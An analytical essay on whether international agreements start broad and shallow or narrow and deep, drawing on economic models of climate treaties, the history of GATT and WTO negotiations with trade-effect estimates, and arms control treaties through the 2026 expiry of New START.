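Halving *α* doesn't halve each member's effort, because a larger group has more gains to count. Although their rule is modest compared with what would be best for the group, each of the fourteen members removes more than each of the three.

This improvement is limited, because no member of a stable agreement removes more than about 3.7*a*, however small *α* becomes. If there are 20 countries and *a* is 1, under a rule loose enough to keep them all in the agreement they together remove about 72 units, compared with 400 under full cooperation.

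In *Modesty Pays*, an earlier version of the argument, Finus (2004) also asked whether an existing strict agreement could gain members by loosening its rule. Outsiders already benefit from the members' cuts, so a slight loosening doesn't attract them. In one example, which gives the same results as the model here, three members have to lower *α* to 0.65 before others gain by joining, and the agreement then has five members. He found that newcomers will join only if total emissions fall, because otherwise they would bear extra costs for no benefit. Countries that start with no agreement have less protection against a poor outcome, and could settle on a modest scheme that is worse than the ambitious one.

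In the same model, tightening the agreement later can drive members out. With 20 countries and *α* at 0.5, each of the six members gets a payoff of 27.5. If they decide to count all of one another's gains, each removes 6 units and gets 32, but a member that leaves gets 39.5. Members keep leaving until only three remain, with 21.5 each. The reluctant members joined because the rule was modest, so they may leave if it becomes stricter.

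### When many weak pledges beat a few strong ones

Harstad uses a similar model to compare the Kyoto Protocol, whose members negotiated binding targets together, with the Paris Agreement, whose members choose their own. He argues that countries choosing their own targets will promise a little more than they would out of self-interest alone, because a disappointing pledge could lead others to reject or ignore the agreement. In his model, each country therefore gives other members' interests a weight *w* between 0 and 1 when choosing its pledge.

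The largest stable agreement then has 1 + 2/*w* members, which is three if *w* is 1 and nine if *w* is 0.25. In an agreement with *m* members, each contributes *w*(*m* − 1) units, on a suitable scale. This is 2 units in both cases, so the total is 6 units with three members and 18 with nine.

The advantage of weak pledges disappears if there are too few countries to attract. If only four countries matter and *w* is 0.25, all four join but contribute 3 units in total, half of what three countries would contribute under the stricter procedure. Weak pledges are also a mistake if many countries would accept strict terms anyway. Eight countries committed to joining would contribute 56 units with *w* at 1. European Union members are an example, since none of them can easily stay out of a treaty that the others have joined.

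Harstad suggests that the Kyoto procedure may have suited the 1990s and the Paris procedure the 2010s. By then, emerging economies had added to the number of important emitters, and some of Kyoto's original members would no longer accept its kind of target. This plausibly explains the change, but, as he acknowledges, two agreements are far too few to test the explanation.

### Treaties that bind the next government

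Governments may also join weak treaties to restrain their successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024) argue in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* that a party in power prefers to spend money on its own priorities and leave environmental protection to later governments, but knows that they will be tempted to delay too. A treaty that takes effect after the current government has made its own spending decisions lets that government commit its successors at little cost to itself.

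Suppose governments give the future 80 percent of the weight that a fully patient government would. In the model, they want their successors to protect the environment 25 percent more than those successors will choose to. They will sign a treaty that requires up to 50 percent more, even if no other country does anything in return. Fully patient governments would not sign such a treaty, because they could expect their successors to do what they themselves wanted.

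This may explain why the Ramsar Convention on wetlands has grown from 23 members when it came into force in 1975 to 172 now. A country that joins has to designate at least one wetland on its own territory for protection. Existing members don't have to protect more wetlands when another country joins, so under the free-riding model newcomers would have no reason to join. Harstad and Kessler add that democracies, where power changes hands more often, are more likely than autocracies to join environmental treaties.

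The argument is much stronger for wetlands than for climate change, because wetlands mostly benefit the country that protects them. Harstad and Kessler also studied strict agreements, in which members take full account of the harm they do to one another. If pollution harms each foreign country a tenth as much as it harms the polluter, governments with the 80 percent weight can sustain an agreement with eight members. For carbon dioxide, which they treat as harming every country equally, the limit is still three members. The argument also requires a treaty that later governments find hard to leave, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice after a change of president.

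Weak agreements may also have shorter lives. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) models countries that contribute to a lasting public good and can join or leave an agreement at any time. Suppose a contribution costs a country 3 and eventually brings every country a benefit of 1. If members count all of one another's benefits, contributing becomes worthwhile with three members. If they count half of those benefits, it takes five members, and if they count a quarter, it takes nine. Nobody wants to leave, because one departure would end everyone's contributions. Each member contributes the same amount, so the agreement that asks members to count only a quarter produces the most of the public good.

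If the benefits will end at a fixed date, each new contribution becomes less valuable as that date approaches. It then takes more members to make contributing worthwhile, so membership grows until even full membership is not enough. Loose agreements reach that point sooner, but Colombo and colleagues found that they produced more welfare overall, which gives founders a reason to accept a loose agreement that may not last. The growth in membership is less relevant to founders who hope to deepen their agreement, because it is caused by the approaching end date and the rule never becomes stricter.

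### How members might strengthen a weak agreement

Supporters of incremental cooperation usually distinguish promises that governments have no reason to break from promises that tempt them to cheat. Governments can make the first kind immediately, even if the gains are small. In the process they can set up reliable reporting, learn whom to trust and build political support for the second kind. Many supporters also want smaller groups to work on subjects such as soot, forests or new technology without waiting for every country to agree. They accept that such cooperation could remain shallow, but think demanding strict universal rules at once is more likely to end in deadlock.

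Sharing information is probably the best-understood way to strengthen an agreement. Governments that were unsure how serious acid rain was had more reason to accept limits once joint research had reduced their doubts. Monitoring also makes strict promises easier to enforce. In one of Harstad's models, members stop cooperating permanently if they notice a violation. If they give the next period half the weight of the present one, they can sustain the cut that is best for the group only when they are certain to notice cheating. With a one in two chance of noticing, they can sustain two-thirds of that cut, and with a one in five chance, only a third. Better monitoring therefore allows deeper cuts, but only because members are willing to punish the violations they notice.

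Governments can come to trust an institution as they see how it treats them, as happened with the European Court of Human Rights. But a government's good record on easy promises is only weak evidence that it will keep hard ones, for the reasons Downs gave. Governments learn more by seeing others keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

Weak measures can also build domestic backing for stronger ones. Modest support for wind and solar power, for example, helps companies that will later lobby for stricter limits on coal. But the same measures may provoke coal companies and their workers to organise. Whether an agreement becomes easier to strengthen depends on which side gains more influence.

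A secretariat and permanent committees can keep working between negotiations. The treaty on trade in endangered species originally had no system for dealing with violations. In 1979 its members created a standing committee, which began reviewing individual countries and later began recommending that members suspend trade with persistent violators, though the treaty's text doesn't specifically provide for this. Bodansky and Diringer use the case to show that members can strengthen an agreement without rewriting it. The treaty's focus on trade helped, since members already controlled the permits they would need to withhold.

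Founders can also write a scheduled review into the original agreement, so that the members who most want stronger commitments don't have to persuade everyone else to reopen the subject. Governments must then discuss them at the review, though they can still refuse.

Falling costs let members deepen an agreement, but only if they update its obligations. In the six-member example with *a* at 1, each member removes 3 units and would remove 1 unit alone, so the agreement's depth in practice is 2 units each. If new technology halved the cost of removing pollution, each country would remove 2 units alone, and members that still counted half of the group's gains would remove 6. Depth would double to 4 units, and all six would still want to stay. But if the text still required only 3 units, depth would fall to 1.

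### What can keep it weak

The most direct obstacle is the veto that a consensus rule gives the least willing member. In the fifteen-state example, this veto limited the inclusive treaty to a cut of 6 percent. A state can also use its veto to win concessions on other issues. The consensus rule has caused trouble in world trade talks too.

Founders often accept consensus decision-making because it gives every member a veto, which reassures reluctant states that others won't impose stricter rules on them. The veto therefore helps the agreement gain members but also makes it hard to deepen. Keen members can get around the veto by writing a separate protocol, but they then lose some of the breadth that was the main advantage of starting with everyone.

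Other early choices can be just as hard to change. The 1992 climate convention divided its members into developed and developing countries and gave the first group heavier duties. Its drafters expected countries to move between the groups as they grew richer, but Bodansky and Diringer found that the division had become entrenched. Countries that benefited from the original classification had little reason to give it up.

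A weak agreement may also relieve the pressure for a strong one. Ministers can point to the treaty they signed, and voters may assume that governments are dealing with the problem. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have agreed to without the weak option. The Vienna Convention on ozone, at least, did not prevent a binding protocol two years later.

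### The climate agreements as a test

Negotiators of the 1992 convention disagreed about whether developed countries should accept binding targets or make pledges for others to review. They compromised on a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels. The convention also required developed countries to report on their national programmes, and members to review at their first conference whether the commitments were adequate.

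As supporters of the scheduled review had hoped, governments at that first conference in 1995 decided to negotiate binding targets, and they completed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. A nearly universal but weak convention led to much stricter obligations within five years. This is the best evidence from climate policy that an agreement can start broad and then deepen, at least in its formal obligations.

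But the stricter obligations covered far fewer countries, and only 37 had binding targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada ratified it but withdrew in 2011 after finding its target costly. Harstad and Kessler note that eastern European members had very lax targets. The outcome resembles the six-member example, in which tightening the rule drives members away, although real countries had many other reasons for refusing targets.

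Governments began negotiating a second round of targets in 2005. Several developed countries refused to accept new ones unless the United States and the large emerging economies also made commitments. At Copenhagen in 2009, national leaders wrote a political accord outside the formal talks. The conference did not formally adopt it, but more than 80 countries registered pledges. Governments were trying roughly the system of pledges and reviews that some had proposed before the 1992 convention.

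The Paris Agreement of 2015 made that system permanent. Nearly every country joined, and each has to submit a new pledge every five years that goes further than its last, though the pledges themselves are not legally binding. The agreement combines several of the proposed ways to strengthen a weak agreement, including regular reporting, a secretariat and a fixed timetable. It also avoids part of the consensus problem, because a country can strengthen its own pledge without anyone else's permission.

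Countries were due to submit their third round of pledges in 2025. By the end of September that year, only 60 parties, responsible for 63 percent of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's emissions gap report of November 2025. The report's estimates of warming this century had fallen since the previous year:

| Assumption | Estimate in 2024 | Estimate in 2025 |
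|---|---|---|
| Countries fully carry out their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Countries continue their current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C |

The new pledges account for less of this fall than the table suggests. Changes in method explained about 0.1 degrees of it, and the programme expected the American withdrawal from Paris to cancel another 0.1. If countries carried out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 15 percent below the 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2 degrees would require a cut of about 35 percent, and 1.5 degrees about 55 percent. Global emissions still grew by 2.3 percent in 2024.

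The longer trend is more encouraging. Projected warming was 3 to 3.5 degrees when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and it has fallen since. But the agreement can't have caused all of that improvement. Solar power became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and much of that drop in price came before the agreement, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. Countries also built clean power to reduce air pollution, create export industries and import less fuel. If governments only pledged what they were already doing for these reasons, the agreement would appear to deepen every five years while changing very little.

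Share prices offer a small clue about the effect of Paris itself, because the cost of solar panels did not suddenly change when governments reached the agreement. Colombo and colleagues cite research showing that an index of solar companies rose by 1.9 percent after the agreement, while shares in Peabody Energy, a large American coal company, fell by 11.3 percent. Investors apparently expected the agreement to make some difference. But these are only short-term movements in a few prices, and the study of collective reciprocity discussed earlier found no distinguishable effect of Kyoto or Paris on emissions.

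The five-yearly timetable allows a better test. Researchers could forecast each country's emissions shortly before a deadline, using the technology prices and policies of the time, and then see whether the government adopts stronger measures than the forecast assumed. They would have to compare policies as well as pledges, because governments are now doing much less than their current pledges require. They would also need better forecasts, because the uncertainty about what a country would emit anyway can exceed the cut it promises.

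## What happened to depth as the world trade system grew?

Trade has a longer record than climate policy. Twenty-three countries negotiated the GATT in 1947, and its successor, the WTO, had 164 members by 2018. Researchers can also estimate depth in practice more directly for trade than in most fields, because governments record how much each pair of countries trades and countries joined the system at different times.

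### Eight rounds of negotiation

The GATT lasted 47 years, although its founders meant it to be temporary. The WTO's *The GATT years* recounts that more than 50 countries were negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, investment and services as well as trade. Meanwhile, a smaller group started talks on tariffs alone. Its 23 members signed the GATT in October 1947 and applied their tariff cuts "provisionally" while they waited for the larger organisation. The larger group finished the charter in March 1948, but some legislatures would not ratify it, and in 1950 the United States government gave up trying to persuade Congress.

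So a charter that was broad and ambitious from the start failed, while a narrower deal among fewer countries survived. This only weakly supports starting small, because the most serious opposition came from the US Congress, which would have had to approve the charter no matter how many countries had signed it.

GATT members then held seven more rounds of talks. The participant numbers below come from the WTO, and the Uruguay Round tariff figure comes from a GATT table reproduced by the FAO, the United Nations food agency.

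| Round | Countries taking part | Tariff cuts | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 45,000 concessions, affecting about a fifth of world trade | Basic trade rules |
| Four rounds, 1949–1961 | 13 to 38 | Modest | None |
| Kennedy, 1964–1967 | 62 | About 35% on industrial goods | Anti-dumping measures |
| Tokyo, 1973–1979 | 102 | About a third in the nine main industrial markets | Subsidies, technical standards and other non-tariff barriers |
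| Uruguay, 1986–1994 | 123 | 40% on developed countries' industrial goods | Services, intellectual property, agriculture, textiles, a new disputes system |

According to the Hinrich Foundation, a philanthropic group that promotes trade, the United States cut its tariffs by 35 percent in the first round, and progress was modest for the next 15 years. Later percentage cuts were about as large, but they applied to much lower tariffs. A one-third cut takes ten points off a 30 percent tariff, but in the Tokyo Round it took little more than two points off the average industrial tariff, lowering it to 4.7 percent. The Uruguay Round cut developed countries' industrial tariffs from 6.3 to 3.8 percent.

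By then tariffs were no longer the main obstacle to trade in many industries. During the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, governments in Western Europe and North America turned to other ways of protecting their producers, such as making deals with exporting countries to share out markets and heavily subsidising their own farmers. The GATT's limits on tariffs were stricter than ever, but a government that replaces a tariff with a quota may keep out just as many imports as before, so its obligations can deepen on paper while its behaviour hardly changes.

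### Different promises for different members

Each GATT member bargained with its trading partners over its own list of maximum tariffs, which made it easier to admit reluctant countries.

Suppose country A cuts its tariff on steel from 20 to 10 percent, and country B cuts its tariff on cloth from 30 to 20 percent in return. GATT rules require both to offer their new rates to every other member. Steelmakers in country C now also pay 10 percent in A, although C has promised nothing. C's presence has not weakened the bargain between A and B, as Gilligan would expect when members can take on separate obligations, but C is now a free rider. If C sells more steel to A than B does, A would do better to wait to make the cut until C offers something too. Negotiators therefore usually bargained over each product with its main supplier, and countries that supplied little could join and promise little.

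Reciprocity also helped sustain the bargains. Staiger (2018), in *Trade Agreements, Tariff Bargaining, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring*, explains that a large importer can shift part of the cost of a tariff onto foreign exporters, who lower their prices to keep their customers. This tempts the importer to set tariffs that are too high for the world as a whole. The temptation largely disappears if its partners can respond with proportionate tariff increases of their own. Like other targeted penalties, this response doesn't endanger the agreement itself.

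In the Tokyo Round, members extended the same flexibility from tariffs to rules. They wrote nine separate agreements on subjects such as subsidies, technical standards, customs valuation and government purchasing. Most members did not sign most of them, and the signatories were mainly industrialised countries. People called the agreements "codes" because they did not bind the whole membership. The codes let small groups of members make deeper commitments within a wide agreement.

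### One package for everyone

The Uruguay Round ended most of this choice. Governments that wanted to join the new WTO had to accept nearly all of its agreements together, an arrangement known as the single undertaking. Five of the nine codes were amended and became binding on every member. The other four stayed voluntary, and members later ended the two on beef and dairy products.

A package can make a deep agreement easier to reach. A government that dislikes new rules on patents may accept them in return for better access to foreign markets for its farmers, and it can point to the farmers' gains when other industries complain. The WTO credits the package with making agricultural reform possible after years of failure.

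Everyone signed because of pressure as well as the trade-offs. The United States and the European Community planned to join the WTO and leave the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg called this a "raw use of power". The tactic resembles the penalties on outsiders that economists have proposed for climate agreements, except that the two powers aimed it at existing GATT members.

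The WTO's rules were deeper on paper than the GATT's. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required every member's consent, including the loser's. Research from 2000 found that losing governments complied fully with only about two-fifths of the rulings against them, and did not comply at all with nearly a third. In the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

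### The Doha Round

WTO members began a new round of negotiations at Doha in 2001 and effectively abandoned it in 2015. They still decided by consensus and treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed, and this time they could not finish the package.

Supporters of starting broad can correctly point out that participation rose fivefold from 1947 to 1994 while the rules spread from tariffs to services and patents. Supporters of starting deep can answer, also correctly, that the early members were mostly like-minded and already accounted for a large share of world trade, and that the talks stalled once the membership became large and varied.

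GATT members seldom used the majority voting that the 1947 text allowed. They decided by consensus through all eight rounds, so consensus alone cannot explain why Doha failed. In the Tokyo Round, a government that disliked a code could stay out of it and let the others go ahead. Under a single undertaking, it could avoid an obligation only by holding up the whole package. In the Uruguay Round, the two largest markets could overcome such resistance by threatening to leave. By the 2000s, China, India and Brazil were such important markets that the threat would have been much less convincing.

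WTO members have done better with narrower subjects. In 2013 they agreed to simplify customs procedures, and they let each developing country choose when many of the obligations would take effect for it. A wide membership could still add rules when members didn't all have to accept the same ones at the same time.

### Did the effect on trade shrink?

The political scientists Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge argue that consensus made both the GATT and the WTO shallower in practice as they grew, a claim they tested in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference draft from February 2021. With more members, they reason, more governments can block new rules, which creates more opportunities to replace forbidden tariffs with barriers that are still allowed. More governments can also obstruct enforcement. The WTO removed the loser's veto over rulings, but any member can still block the appointment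 of judges to its appeals court. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the court had one judge left and needed three to hear a case.

The study compares trade between members with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries should trade based on factors such as their size and the distance between them. The data contain 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. The model accounts for lasting features of each pair, such as a shared language, and for everything that affects one country's total imports or exports in a given year, such as a recession.

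On average, two GATT members traded about 7 percent more with each other than they otherwise would have, and two WTO members about 15 percent more. Bearce and colleagues then estimated how this effect changed with the number of members. They report effects in logarithms, so 0.18 means about 20 percent more trade and 0.39 means about 48 percent more.

| Members | Effect on trade between two members (log points) |
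|---|---|
| GATT with 10 members (1948) | 0.18 |
| GATT with more than about 60 members (from about 1964) | Not distinguishable from zero |
| WTO with 98 members (1995) | 0.39 |
| WTO with about 148 members (2005) | Not distinguishable from zero |

This is some of the first statistical evidence that an organisation lost depth as it gained members, but the evidence for the GATT is weak. An effect can stop being statistically significant without falling much. The margin of error for the GATT's estimated decline includes no decline, and the estimate is only borderline significant when the data stop in 1994. The coefficients imply that membership raised trade by 20 percent when the GATT had 10 members and still raised it by about 9 percent when it had 60.

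A smaller effect on each pair of members can also add up to more trade. Ten members form 45 pairs and sixty form 1,770, so the larger GATT probably created far more trade in total, unless the newcomers traded very little.

The evidence on the WTO is statistically stronger, although the draft's text gives an effect of 0.39 at 98 members, while the coefficients in its table give about 0.65. Either way, the effect falls steeply by 2005.

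The meaning of the fall is less clear, because the WTO did not really start small in 1995. The count dropped to 98 that year because many GATT members had not finished ratifying the new treaty, and it did not return to the 1994 level until 1997. Most of the countries that joined in those two years had already been in the system and had taken part in the Uruguay Round. The GATT's starting figure has a similar problem, since only ten countries had joined by the middle of 1948 but several other founders followed within months. In both cases, part of the growth the study measures came from late paperwork rather than from admitting less keen states.

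The average can also fall without any change for the older members. If countries that joined after 1995 gained less from membership than the founders did, each new arrival would lower the average. To find out whether the WTO became shallower for its original members, researchers would have to track those members separately.

The study also does not test the effect of consensus directly, because it shows how trade varied with the number of members in two organisations that both used consensus. Showing that the veto was responsible would require a comparable organisation that grew while deciding by majority vote. The European Union might be the nearest candidate, but it differs from the WTO in too many other ways.

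One result supports starting broad. The WTO's average effect was twice the GATT's, even though the WTO had many more members for most of its existence. The difference is not quite significant in the full sample, but it is significant when the two periods are analysed separately. The Uruguay package may therefore have deepened the system, although the effect faded afterwards.

### Other ways of measuring the effect

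Bearce and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other methods. Their main model uses logarithms, so it excludes pairs of countries with zero trade, and it also leaves out very small trade flows. One of the other methods, Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, uses the original trade values and keeps all of these pairs, which raises the number of observations to 1,039,979. With this method, GATT membership has no clear effect however many members the GATT had, so there is no sign that it became less effective as it grew. The WTO does fit that pattern, since its effect is significant only below about 125 members.

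The remaining version uses another group's data for 1946 to 2004 and controls less fully for changes within each country. The GATT's effect starts at 0.81, equivalent to 125 percent more trade, and shrinks as members join but stays significant throughout. The WTO's effect disappears at about 134 members. The pattern for the WTO therefore appears in all three methods, while the GATT's estimated depth varies by method, from no effect on trade to more than doubling it.

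In 2004, Andrew Rose reported that membership of the GATT or WTO had little or no effect on trade, and economists have argued about this since. Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers replied in 2007 that Rose had treated some participants as outsiders, because many colonies and newly independent states had GATT rights and obligations without being formal members. When they reclassified those countries, they found a large effect on trade.

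The reclassification matters less than the statistical model. When Bearce and colleagues analyzed the reclassified data and adjusted for each country's circumstances in each year, the combined effect of the two institutions fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Most economists now consider this adjustment standard, because a country's trade with one partner depends on how easily it can trade with others.

However, the allowance may hide part of what the GATT achieved. If a country joins and lowers its tariffs for everybody, it will import more from members and outsiders alike. The model attributes this general increase to the country's circumstances that year, and counts only extra trade between members as an effect of the GATT. The small estimates are therefore good evidence that members gained little advantage over outsiders, but weaker evidence that the GATT did little to change members' behaviour.

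Political ties complicate the comparison too. Davis and Wilf argue in *Joining the Club* that these ties did more than the expected gains from trade to determine which countries joined the GATT and the WTO, some of which were not yet free traders. If two countries become allies and then both join and trade more, the alliance may explain the extra trade. Admitting countries for political reasons could also explain a falling average, because a country admitted for its foreign policy may have had little intention of opening its markets.

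### Agreements among willing members

WTO members that want deeper commitments than the whole membership will accept can make an agreement among themselves, which trade lawyers call a plurilateral agreement. In 1997 a group of members completed a deal to remove tariffs on computers and other information technology. They gave the tariff-free rate to every WTO member, including those that had promised nothing in return, so outsiders had little reason to object. To limit free riding, the group waited to put the deal into effect until participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products.

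Preferential trade agreements, such as the one between the United States, Canada and Mexico, offer lower tariffs only to their members. In the main model of Bearce and colleagues, these agreements raise trade between members by about 50 percent, far more than the GATT or the WTO does. Bearce and colleagues suggest that governments turned to these smaller groups because the WTO was already weak, whereas many economists have blamed the agreements for weakening it.

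More trade between members does not always benefit the world, because a country may switch from a cheap supplier outside the agreement to a more expensive one inside it. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger conclude that the WTO's structure tends to encourage outcomes its member governments regard as efficient, but that it is less clear whether preferential agreements do the same. The larger effect is therefore good evidence of depth, but not necessarily of a better trading system.

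The main dispute in 2026 is over rules for electronic commerce. A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that sign it, but it needs the consent of all WTO members to enter the WTO's rulebook. Opponents had twice used this requirement to keep an agreement on digital trade out of the rulebook. At a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, 66 members decided to bring the agreement into force among themselves and to keep seeking its adoption by the WTO, according to Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*. These members were fewer than half of the WTO's membership but represented 70 percent of world trade. The United States was not among them because its government was still considering the agreement, according to Insider.gr.

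India, one of the main opponents, argues that members should adopt trade agreements together and by consensus. It also blocked a plurilateral agreement meant to encourage investment in developing countries, because it feared the agreement would weaken its negotiating power. This fear is reasonable. If rich countries can get the rules they want by forming smaller groups, they have less reason to offer India concessions on the subjects it cares about, and its veto over everything else becomes less valuable.

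The electronic commerce group avoided the veto only by acting outside the rulebook. By July the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's WTO status, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in early October the United States criticised the head of the WTO for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union defended her right to do so. It's too early to tell whether the agreement will change how its members treat digital trade or only record what they already do.

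WTO members are also discussing whether to change how they make decisions. Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026) reports that a draft plan at the Cameroon conference listed decision-making among the main issues and set a timetable for progress. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) concludes that by late October the talks had produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement.

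Opposition to plurilateral agreements also comes from countries that take part in them. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about them in the reform talks, although two-thirds of its members take part in the investment agreement. A government may like a particular agreement and still want the power to block the next one. In practice, making such agreements easier to adopt would require a consensus, so the governments that value their veto most would have to agree to weaken it.

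## Have arms control agreements deepened, widened or stalled?

Cheating is more dangerous in arms control than in trade. When a government breaks a trade agreement, its partners usually lose some exports and can respond in kind. A state that has given up weapons may be in danger as soon as a rival cheats, and a rival that never joined can be just as dangerous. Five sets of agreements show how far governments have got despite these risks.

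| Field | Members at the start | Members now | Main obligations added | How members check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 43 ratifications needed (1970) | About 190 | Wider inspection rights from 1997, for states that accept them | International inspectors |
| Nuclear testing | 3 (1963) | About 125 in the partial ban | A limit on size in 1974; a full ban in 1996, not in force | Satellites, seismic stations and other sensors |
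| Biological weapons | 22 ratifications needed (1975) | Nearly 190 | Annual exchange of information | No inspections |
| Strategic nuclear arms | 2 (1972) | None, since the last treaty expired in 2026 | Cuts from 1991 | Satellites, later also inspections |
| Missile exports | 7 (1987) | 35, with about 145 in a weaker code | More types of missile covered from 1993 | No inspections |

### How much did the Cold War treaties change?

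Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945 and found little depth in most of them. Some, such as the hot line between Washington and Moscow, did not limit weapons at all. Others banned weapons from places where neither superpower planned a major system, including Antarctica, outer space and the seabed. Governments kept these promises for decades, but they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Downs and colleagues added that each side probably expected the other to retaliate against an open violation, so even these treaties had some unwritten enforcement.

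They took a similar view of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers gave up nationwide defences against missiles. Neither had the technology or the money for a major system at the time. The treaty allowed each side two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union did not want a site at a missile field, and the US Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each, a stricter rule that took away nothing either of them much wanted.

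The ABM Treaty then grew deeper without any further change to its text. As missile defence improved, the United States became more likely to build a large system if nothing stopped it, so the treaty prevented more than it had in 1972. Better technology deepened the treaty by making the banned activity more attractive, whereas it can make a fixed pollution limit shallower. Downs and his co-authors expected the stronger side to put growing pressure on the treaty, and thought in 1996 that this had already begun. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

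A treaty that bans a weapon nobody wants yet may therefore be more useful than it seems when it is signed. But the ABM case also suggests that such a treaty will be hardest to keep once states start to want the weapon.

### Strategic arms: deeper between two states

The talks that produced the ABM Treaty also produced the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) explains that American officials were trying to slow the growth of Soviet forces and were not seriously considering reductions. The 1972 interim agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of land-based intercontinental launchers. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add submarine-launched missiles and improve their existing missiles.

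SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required reductions in launchers or bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise 40 percent by 1985. Downs and his co-authors found that, counting the cruise missiles each bomber could carry, the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

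The treaties limited launchers partly because satellites let each side count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. Deeper agreements needed on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted until Mikhail Gorbachev changed its policy in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 then abolished a class of missiles, and inspectors monitored compliance. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let inspectors count the warheads on missiles they chose.

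This looks like strong evidence that a small agreement can deepen. Downs and his co-authors hesitated over INF and START because the cuts were large only by comparison with what a Cold War Soviet Union, which no longer existed, would have built. They likened this to measuring NATO's effect on Germany against German behaviour during the Second World War. Their caution was reasonable in 1996, but it applies less to New START, which Russia negotiated long after the Soviet collapse.

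New START's inspections ended years before its limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought to defeat it in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

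Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible. It also dismissed a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months, saying any extension would have to be formal, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported. Nearly eight months later, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

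In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their statement with helping to prepare for the INF Treaty two years later. But the precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting regularly in 1985.

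The expiry of New START offers a rare test of the treaty's depth. If the American and Russian arsenals both stay near the old limits for several years, the treaty was probably not restraining them much by the end. If the two countries load more warheads onto missiles they already have, the limits probably were a significant restraint, although a build-up aimed at China would be harder to interpret.

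### Why no third power joined

START gained members after the Soviet Union broke up, when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties and agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. But the treaty had already covered those weapons when they were Soviet, and no other nuclear power ever accepted its limits.

The United States now wants China in any new agreement. US official Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", while Russia says Britain and France should be covered too, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China refuses to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Official US-Chinese talks on nuclear arms resumed briefly in late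 2023 and then stalled, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Two rivals can accept equal limits at any level, but adding a third country to an agreement may leave no limits above zero that all three accept. Suppose American planners want at least as many warheads as Russia and China have together, while Russia and China each insist on at least as many as the United States. If the United States has *U* warheads, the other two must have at least *U* each, so the United States needs at least 2*U*, which is possible only if *U* is zero.

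If the United States dropped that demand, it could accept the same limit as Russia and China. But a common limit of 1,550 warheads would let China greatly expand its arsenal, while a common limit of 600 would require the other two to give up most of their weapons. Separate limits can bring reluctant states into a pollution treaty, but they are much less attractive here because a country with a low warhead limit may see its rival's high limit as a threat.

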